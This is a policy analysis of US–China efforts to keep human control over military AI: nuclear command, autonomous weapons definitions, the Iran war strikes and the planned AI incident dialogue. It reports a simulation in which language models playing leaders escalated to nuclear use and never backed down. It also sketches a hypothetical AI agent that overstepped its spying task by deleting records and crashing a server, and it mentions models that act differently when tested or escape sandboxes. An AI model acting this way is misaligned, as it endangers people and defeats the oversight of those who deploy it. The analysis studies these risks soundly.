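The Trump administration has formally kept the American policy. In March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word in testimony to Congress. He also testified that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The two aims can conflict, because a person who has to keep up with a faster system may have less time to question it.

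Congress has passed a weaker rule than some of its members wanted. In 2023, members of both parties introduced a bill to ban federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control", but it did not become law. The annual defense act of December 2024 instead made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. This policy gives commanders a standard, but it is easier to get around than a ban on spending.

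The current administration's commitment to all this is less clear. Sullivan said in Lima that he had "obviously" received no assurances from Trump's team about the statement. The administration did not publish a nuclear posture review in 2025, and its AI policy does not address how AI should be used in nuclear command, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

### Chinese rules and practice

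China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and repeated this in policy papers in May and November 2025. A country that intends to fire only after an attack has less need to decide quickly than one that might fire on a warning. It can wait until it knows the explosions are real, as long as enough of its missiles and leaders survive.

But China may be moving away from waiting to absorb a nuclear strike before retaliating. The Pentagon reports that China is developing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which amounts to launch on warning. China has not announced such a policy, but as Saalman notes, it says in its November 2025 paper that it is building up "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". Those abilities would let China launch on warning, though they do not prove that it intends to. If China adopted launch on warning, its leaders would depend much more on the sensors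 and software that the Lima statement leaves out.

The November paper calls for human control of all "relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear weapons, returning to the broader wording China used at the United Nations in 2021. This wording could cover more than the Lima statement because it applies to whole weapons systems as well as to decisions, but it is vaguer because China does not say which systems are relevant. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that weapons should remain under human control, AsiaOne reported.

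### The vote at the United Nations

Neither government has publicly withdrawn the Lima statement or been eager to extend it. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on December 1, takes note of the Lima statement but goes much further. It demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, including any AI in them, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this.

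The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it and China abstained. According to RSIS, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed a separate resolution that year, on military AI in general, because it objected to a "global governance regime" for AI.

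A government can vote against the resolution and still oppose letting machines launch missiles. The United States and China both seem to support human control of the decision while wanting AI in the systems that inform it. The published results of Trump and Xi's four meetings do not repeat the Lima sentence, and the understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen concerns military operations in general.

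### AI in the two arsenals

In her February 2026 study, Saalman searched official documents and technical, media and industry reports for signs of AI in American, Chinese and Indian nuclear forces. Her findings for China include the use of AI to make guidance more precise for the DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and to support decision-making and threat awareness in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. In the United States, she found signs that AI is used to maintain B-52 bombers, manage the nuclear stockpile and test communications equipment. American nuclear laboratories also use OpenAI's models.

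These uses carry very different risks. A model that predicts when a bomber needs a new part has little to do with any decision to launch, but one that sorts radar signals could shape what a leader believes about an attack. Saalman's evidence from China is therefore most important where it concerns radars and early warning.

The study cannot show which country has gone further. The United States publishes far more about its nuclear forces, with China "a distant second", so a longer list of American uses may only reflect greater openness. Saalman also counts systems that are only related to nuclear forces, such as drones that could operate alongside nuclear bombers, and she often says only that AI "may have been" added. She does establish that both governments are interested in AI well beyond the one step that Biden and Xi discussed.

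### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Some recent experiments suggest what could go wrong if leaders took advice from language models. In the most detailed one, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. All three companies have since released more capable models.

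Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The scenarios included disputes over resources, threats to a regime's survival and fears of a first strike. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw these options described in words, without numbers showing which were more extreme.

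Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. The simulation told only that model about the accident, so the action looked like a deliberate attack to its opponent.

The table shows how often each model reached three levels of nuclear escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
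|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, while a strategic attack would strike the enemy's homeland. Each model filled 14 of the 42 places in the tournament, so the figures for all-out war represent one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The accident rule produced both of GPT-5.2's cases, although the model had already chosen extreme actions, one of them an expanded nuclear campaign.

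The models' failure to back down is at least as worrying. They had eight ways to make concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model ever used any of them, even when it was losing. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Leaders in a real nuclear alert would also have little time, so a model that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might give very different advice in an emergency. However, Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the other features of those scenarios.

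Press coverage oversimplified the results. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats the widely reported claim that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". That phrase blurs the difference between nuclear threats, battlefield strikes and the destruction of a country. A model deliberately chose all-out war only once in 21 games.

The study also cannot show that people would have been more careful, because no humans played the same games. Payne does cite an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. Another limit is that the models in Payne's games played leaders with full power to act, a role neither government proposes to give them. Models would more plausibly serve as advisers. Researchers would need to test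 how often officials follow a model's bad advice when time is short to learn how dangerous that is.

### What the pledge is worth

Critics can fairly say that the Lima statement required no concession from either side. Sullivan himself saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it "relatively easy to disavow" a launch by algorithm, though they have not formally committed to ruling it out. AI Frontiers argues that the fear of such a launch distracts researchers and policymakers from more realistic dangers.

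But a government might have reasons to automate part of a launch. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Once switched on in a crisis, the system could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if it detected signs of nuclear explosions and could not reach the high command. Chinese strategists also worry about surviving a first strike. In a 2018 report that Saalman cites, two scholars at Tsinghua University warned that AI could help the United States find mobile missile launchers, which would weaken China's ability to retaliate.

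Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited by Payne, suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may also be more credible because humans have less control over them. A promise to keep humans in control could therefore put a government at a disadvantage in the future, even if it doesn't now.

The Lima wording is weakest in this situation, because a leader who switched on a fully automatic version of Perimeter could claim to have made the decision in advance. To rule this out, the two governments would have to agree that human control means making a decision about a particular attack when it happens.

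Sullivan defended the statement mainly by saying that "you need to start somewhere", and others have since tried to build on it. The UN resolution cites the statement and urges other states to make similar declarations. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published Saalman's study, found that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised to keep human control over nuclear decisions (SIPRI 2025). In September 2026, Jiang of Fudan University proposed that the United States and China also ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, according to AsiaOne. Neither government has endorsed the proposal.

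The two governments have done much less. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that nuclear-armed states have not held sustained discussions on how to put the principle into practice, and it calls for a formal, ideally binding, commitment. Two years after Lima, the critics have the stronger case about what the statement has achieved. Its value so far is as a precedent for other limits on military AI.

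The most useful addition would be a promise about how AI is used in warning and advising leaders. Washington could ask Beijing to adopt the wording of the 2022 US policy, which refers to "informing and executing" decisions. For example, each government could promise that before a warning reaches its leader, an officer will check it against data that has not passed through the same AI system. Both could keep using AI in early warning, as they want to. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen would be a good place to propose this, if the three governments set a date.

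## Human control over conventional strikes and cyberattacks

The rule that Bessent described after Shenzhen would apply in many more situations than the Lima statement, because armed forces fire conventional weapons and break into networks far more often than leaders face a nuclear decision. Its reach depends on his terms "involved", "major" and "autonomous", which neither government has defined for this rule.

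### What "involved" and "major" would permit

An air-defence battery is a group of missile launchers linked to a radar, with software that can track incoming missiles and fire at them automatically. The loosest reading of "involved" would count an officer who switches the battery to automatic in the morning as involved in everything it shoots down that day. A stricter reading would require a crew member at the console with the time and authority to stop it from firing. The strictest would require a person to approve every shot, which no navy would accept for a ship facing 30 missiles arriving within a minute.

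Requiring a person to approve every shot does not guarantee human control. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. British investigators found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system. The crew made the decision to fire, but they had little basis for rejecting the software's classification.

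Drone swarms are harder to supervise. Suppose a commander sends 200 drones into a valley with orders to destroy any armored vehicle they find in the next two hours. The commander chose the place, the time and the type of target, which is enough to meet the loosest reading of human control. Supervision would require a working radio link to the drones, which the enemy will try to jam. If a person had to approve each target, ten operators would each have to handle 20 drones, and any drone that lost contact would be unable to attack.

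A commander can satisfy even the strictest reading of the rule with very little thought. If software proposes 400 buildings and a general approves them all in one meeting, a person has approved every target before any missile flies, though the general may have read only the summary page. Unless the rule sets a standard for what the person must know, bulk approval would satisfy it even though a closely supervised air-defence battery would not.

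"Major" could refer to the size of an operation or to its consequences. If it refers to size, the rule leaves out the incidents most likely to start a war between the United States and China, such as a single drone sinking a patrol boat near Taiwan, because they involve little force. The American cruiser *Vincennes* also used little force in July 1988, when it fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board.

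The loosest of Bessent's three versions is that no such operation should be "launched" without a human. A president could satisfy it just by ordering an air campaign.

### How each side defines an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The Department of Defense's updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator is watching and could stop it. Under this definition, an air-defence battery in automatic mode is autonomous even with a full crew at the console.

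A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the Pentagon's definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not. The 200 drones are therefore semi-autonomous if a commander sends them against one column of vehicles that scouts have found, but autonomous if they may attack any armored vehicle in the valley.

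The difference matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the area and time the commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or prompt an operator for more instructions. Supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or very large attacks are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

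Under the directive's main principle, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as a Pentagon official acknowledged when the 2023 version came out, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for copying the phrase from the 2012 version instead of making it clearer. The criticism is fair, since an official could call almost any level of judgment "appropriate". But the review covers specific questions about a weapon's design, testing and operator training, which is more detail than either leader has offered for the Shenzhen rule.

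China has set out its definition mainly for negotiations. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it proposed banning "unacceptable" systems, which it defined by five characteristics. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns by itself, expanding its abilities beyond what people expect.

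China appears to require all five together, and hardly any military would want a weapon that attacks everyone, including its own troops, and cannot be switched off. China described "acceptable" weapons as ones that always remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time. The swarm in the jammed valley fits neither category. Nobody can suspend it, but it attacks only armored vehicles and does not teach itself new abilities.

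The table applies each standard to the three examples.

| Example | Pentagon's 2023 directive | China's 2022 criteria | Bessent's "launched" version of the Shenzhen rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence battery on automatic, with a crew able to stop it | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review when defending a base or crewed ship against a sudden or very large attack | Acceptable | Allowed |
| Drone swarm attacking any armored vehicle in a valley, with no radio link | Autonomous; needs senior approval twice | Neither acceptable nor unacceptable | Allowed if a person ordered the operation |
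| 400 buildings proposed by software and approved together | Software probably not covered, because it is not itself a weapon | Not unacceptable | Allowed |

The last row shows a large gap in the American policy. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a program that only recommends buildings to strike. The missiles then fired at those buildings count as semi-autonomous because a person formally selected each target. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software leading to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would extend the policy to the target list, where AI probably influences the most strikes today.

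Other countries' terms add to the confusion. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares those used by Australia's military partners. Britain's policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". Like Bessent, it uses the word "involvement", but it at least ties it to the circumstances. China has not published an equivalent of the American directive for its commanders, so outsiders cannot tell whether its armed forces use the five criteria or something stricter.

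### The American rules under revision

The American definitions may change quickly. In June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. This is weaker than requiring a person to decide in advance, because an officer who sees a drone hit the wrong truck and then recalls the others has taken corrective action.

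NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* calls the document relatively obscure, but the update has put it at the center of an argument over the use of AI in bombing. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again, but notes that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

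Some senators want to write the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, end its attack and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a register of failures and near misses. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its members evidently believed the Pentagon could use more autonomous weapons and still regulate them. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

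The Pentagon has had trouble carrying out its existing policies. Officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, that weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects surveyed for the watchdog's October 2026 report included target-recognition systems. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The administration also asked Congress to cut the budget of the Pentagon's main weapons-testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang.

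The Pentagon is building an organization to fight with these weapons. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth top-level combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The new command could be a natural place to turn the Shenzhen principle into orders, but it will also have strong reasons to prefer a loose definition.

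### Votes and signatures

The United States and China have rarely supported the same international text on military AI. The table lists their positions on the main ones, none of which is legally binding.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action from the military AI summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American-led political declaration on responsible military AI, 2023 | Launched it | Did not join |
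| First UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Voted for | Abstained |
| Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Voted against | Abstained |
| Declaration from the summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China's position has changed less than America's. It calls for human control and a legal ban, but defines the banned weapons so narrowly that the ban would barely constrain it, and it abstains when others propose something broader. The Biden administration opposed a treaty but supported voluntary principles and tried to persuade other countries to join them. The Trump administration has opposed even non-binding resolutions. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, with the United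 States and Russia voting against it.

The UN's specialist talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft text was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. Neither the United States nor China joined them. The talks work by consensus, so either government can block a result.

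Washington objects to global governance of AI, and Beijing dislikes forums that Western governments lead. A deal between the two would avoid both objections. That may be why Trump could accept a principle in Shenzhen that was much like those his diplomats were opposing in New York. But a bilateral deal would not bind Russia or other drone sellers.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces used AI on a large scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven, a system supplied by the American software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, identifies possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

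If one person had approved 1,000 targets one at a time in 24 hours, without sleeping, each would have received about 86 seconds. That is hardly enough time to read a page, let alone compare two satellite images and check who lives nearby.

But the figure is an average that assumes one person approved every target. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost 29 minutes for each target. Planners also choose many fixed targets, such as radar stations and missile depots, long before a war. If an analyst spent four hours on each of 1,000 targets, 25 analysts could finish in 20 eight-hour working days. A high rate of strikes is therefore compatible with careful checking if people did the checking beforehand.

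There were too many targets for a single commander to examine each one that day, so senior officers must have delegated decisions or approved targets in groups. Anyone rechecking a target would also have had little time. A target file that was correct in January may be wrong in March, and the faster a force works through its list, the more it depends on old files still being correct.

According to AsiaOne, Chinese State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in Iran. An official who sees AI as a reason for American success is unlikely to want China's forces to use less of it.

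### The school in Minab

An American strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. American officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began.

Palantir rejects the suggestion that Maven caused the strike, saying there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

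These accounts could all be true. Software can work as its makers intended and still recommend a school if its database lists the building as a military site. In that case, Palantir's statement would be true, and so would the officials' complaint that people relied too heavily on the system. Amodei's statement that a human decides may also be true, but it explains little, because the person who approved the strike could have been reading the same outdated file. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI chose the target, ranked it, summarized the evidence or had no part in it.

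The Shenzhen rule, as Bessent described it, would not have prevented the strike. Trump ordered the war, and according to Amodei, people made the final decisions in it. A more useful rule would require someone to check recent images to confirm that a building still matches its description in the file. A military could do this quickly for a remote radar station, but it would take longer in a town, where mistakes kill more people.

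Amodei's ignorance of Claude's role also shows how little AI suppliers may know about what happens to their models. Anthropic had tried to keep some control by contract. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company after it refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Trump's June memorandum goes further and directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block a system that American forces depend on. A reasonable argument for this is that an unelected company should not be able to switch off an army's software in battle. But it means that any limits on how the model is used will have to come from the government.

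### Cyberattacks and the human who starts them

Directive 3000.09 explicitly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. The Shenzhen rule might cover them if a cyberattack counts as a "major military operation", but Bessent did not mention them. The most specific proposals come from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua Track 2 talks. They published American and Chinese views in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026, two weeks before the Washington summit.

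Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, AsiaOne reported. Jiang likewise wants to keep AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Those protections might ban attacks on a power grid altogether, depending on how the governments wrote them, whereas Sisson's rule would still let a human order one. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

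Sisson's rule depends on what counts as starting an attack. Suppose an American officer sends an AI agent into a Chinese military network to collect information. The agent deletes some records to hide its tracks, which crashes a server that also carries messages for China's missile forces. No one approved sabotage, but the Chinese see a nuclear communications link fail after an American intrusion. To prevent this, the rule would have to apply when a person gives an agent access to a protected network, before it does any damage. Both countries spy on each other's networks, so they would find this broader rule much harder to accept.

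Specifying which networks are protected is also difficult. Hospitals are easy to identify, but nuclear command systems share satellites and cables with ordinary military communications, and no government wants to give its rival a list of the ones that matter most. The operators of an AI agent might not know that a server had any nuclear role.

China's investigators could learn from the crashed server which commands the agent ran and perhaps where it came from, but not what the officer had told it to do, because a faulty agent, a hijacked one and one following its instructions can leave the same traces. American officials might need days to find out which had happened, and by then they would have an obvious reason to call a deliberate attack an accident. Chinese leaders would know this, so they might not believe even a truthful explanation.

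Limits on automatic retaliation would be easier to apply than limits on spying. A government can let software block intruders, isolate computers and change passwords on its own networks at any speed, because these actions harm nobody abroad. It could require human approval before the software enters a foreign network to retaliate. That requirement would interrupt the exchange of automated attacks that Jiang fears without slowing either side's defence of its own networks.

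### The cyber pledge of 2015

The United States and China made an earlier cyber pledge on September 25, 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for military or political purposes, or attacks on infrastructure. In 2014, the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and Obama was considering sanctions when the pledge was made.

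Security companies soon disagreed about whether the pledge was working. CrowdStrike, an American firm, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies, beginning the day after the announcement. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), FireEye, another American firm, found a large fall in intrusions by Chinese groups but dated it from mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye named Xi's reorganization of the armed forces and American pressure as likely causes.

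By 2018 the American government had decided that China was violating the agreement. That November, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A month later, American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from companies in many countries while working with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

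The pledge may have helped for a time. The threat of sanctions gave Xi a reason to restrain hackers, and the military reforms gave him the means. But detected intrusions could also have fallen because the hackers had become better at hiding, or because the work was moving from the armed forces to more skilful intelligence officers. The evidence is too mixed to credit the pledge with most of the decline, but it does show that the pledge was not a lasting success.

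Breaches of the 2015 pledge were also hard to prove because its wording made the purpose of a theft decisive. It forbade stealing a jet engine design for a Chinese manufacturer but not for China's air force, and the two thefts look identical on the victim's network. A rule that a human must start every cyberattack has a similar weakness, because it depends on who gave the order inside the other government.

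### The military objections

Officers and defence experts have serious reasons to resist such limits, and the most familiar is speed. A crew cannot approve shots one at a time against a large missile attack, and defenders of computer networks face attacks that unfold in seconds. Speed is a good argument for automatic defence, which the Pentagon's directive already allows. The argument is much weaker for planned air strikes or for breaking into a foreign power grid, where the attacker chooses when to act and can usually wait another hour.

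Jamming is a stronger objection to requiring human approval. A drone that needs permission to attack cannot do so once the enemy cuts its radio link, so a strict approval rule would favor whoever has the best jammers. Before launch, commanders can reduce the problem by limiting the drone to a particular enemy formation, a small area and a short period, and by programming it to turn back if it finds anything else. Some drones would then return without attacking real targets, a military disadvantage that supporters of human control should acknowledge.

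*Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an opinion article by two AI specialists in Breaking Defense, questions the standard view that no machine should use lethal force without human approval. It proposes a new way of training AI so that human choices guide it. Better training could make a weapon behave more as its commander would wish, but it would not help a commander who faces a situation that nobody thought of during training, which is when a human decision is most valuable.

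Machines may also make fewer mistakes than tired or frightened soldiers. In his June memorandum, Trump predicted that AI would allow precise operations that reduce harm to civilians. If a system can distinguish a tank from a bus more reliably than a gunner can, banning it would cause avoidable deaths. But recognizing an object is only part of deciding whether to attack it. Even a perfectly accurate missile would have destroyed the school in Minab if the target file gave the school's coordinates.

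The hardest objection to human control is that one side might slow its forces down to keep humans in charge while the other only pretends to, and the honest side could then lose a war. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists targeting recommendations, command and control, and autonomous target acquisition among AI's potentially transformative military advantages. Each government already suspects the other. In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

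In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Dong, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that AI-powered weapons can escalate a conflict unexpectedly, perform unreliably in unfamiliar surroundings and erode human oversight, and that these faults also threaten military effectiveness. Whatever the enemy does, an army has its own reasons to avoid a weapon that might attack its troops or start a fight its leaders did not want. This supports strict testing, a working off switch and limits on where a weapon may operate.

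The reply becomes weaker as the weapons improve. Once a swarm reliably attacks only what its commander intended, an army will no longer have a self-interested reason to slow it down for human approval. Bessent told CNBC that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported. That can be true of a rule loose enough to allow all three systems in the table, but a rule that required real human control would slow both armed forces somewhat, and each would want to know that the other was slowed by the same amount.

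## The AI dialogue and the planned channel for reporting incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up the AI Dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. American officials have since said more about what they want from the talks, but neither country has explained how a warning would get from one government to the other.

### A first round inside the trade talks

The dialogue started before the leaders announced it. On September 20, Bessent and Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters for the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Four days later, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

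Most of the agenda concerned tariffs, the new trade and investment boards, and the extension of an earlier trade deal. The Americans also proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026). Bessent told reporters that he wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

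Neither Global Times nor Sedensky names an AI specialist in either delegation. A person involved on the Chinese side said that there had been very little time and that the two countries would take up specific issues in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue will discuss in November"), an October 2026 article by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The first round was therefore probably more like an exchange of opening statements than a technical discussion.

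China's Commerce Ministry said it would stay in touch with the Americans about follow-up work through the same trade consultations. This has some advantages, since the trade teams talk often and He Lifeng is senior enough to take a proposal to Xi. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks AI talks need a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

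But it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. In early November, Greer pressed He in a video call to carry out China's promises on farm purchases and rare earths, while China complained about American trade restrictions, according to *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026). The tariff truce expires in January. If it collapses, the officials responsible for keeping the AI talks going will also be fighting over tariffs.

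The Treasury's role poses a less obvious problem, because the department administers American financial sanctions, including those against foreign hackers. A Chinese company whose model had broken into an American bank would be reluctant to let Beijing report the break-in to a department that could freeze the company's assets. American companies would have a similar worry about China's Commerce Ministry, which can put foreign firms on a trade blacklist. The two governments have not said who will run the incident channel, and it does not have to be either of the ministries that negotiated it.

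### What Bessent said in New York

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on November 10, nine days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. He was speaking at a gala dinner of the nonprofit National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, and the Treasury released his prepared text. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

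He also expected them to compare ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in major military operations. The Shenzhen understanding may have come from an item American officials had already planned for the dialogue. If so, the leaders endorsed the principle before their specialists had publicly compared practices.

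The two governments could exchange best practices for testing without having to share their test results. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested some topics at a Brookings event in October, China Daily reported. One was that some models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested, so a model could pass a safety test and then misbehave in ordinary use. Developers in both countries face this problem, and they could compare methods for detecting it without revealing how they built their models. Sheehan also wondered how to keep models from escaping sandboxes, the closed computing environments in which developers test them.

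Bessent did not commit to slowing AI development and warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Chinese state media covered the speech in less detail. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) reported for Xinhua that the two countries were establishing a dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Their article left out model testing, human judgment and the alert channel.

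The agenda that Yuyuan Tantian described in October overlaps with Bessent's mainly on incidents. It starts with a shared definition of a major risk. The two governments would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side failed to report. The agenda does not include testing before release. Its last item is giving more countries a say in AI governance, which the Trump administration would probably reject, given Kratsios's warning in September.

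### The round due in November

There are no reports of a separate AI Dialogue session in November. During the week of the Washington summit, Bessent said officials would discuss procedures for AI incidents at their next meeting in Shenzhen, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). On November 17, the day before the APEC summit opened in Shenzhen, the two governments still had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

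A week later, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November in an opinion article for the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"). He was summarizing what the governments had announced in September, so his article is weak evidence that no round had taken place. Bessent had planned to be in Shenzhen with Trump, and He Lifeng sat in on the leaders' talks, so the two men could easily have discussed AI without announcing it.

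At the Brookings event, outside experts hoped the round would produce a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving AI incidents that cross borders. A private conversation would have fallen short of this. Chan considered both results feasible, but there is no public sign that the governments achieved either in November.

### What would count as an incident

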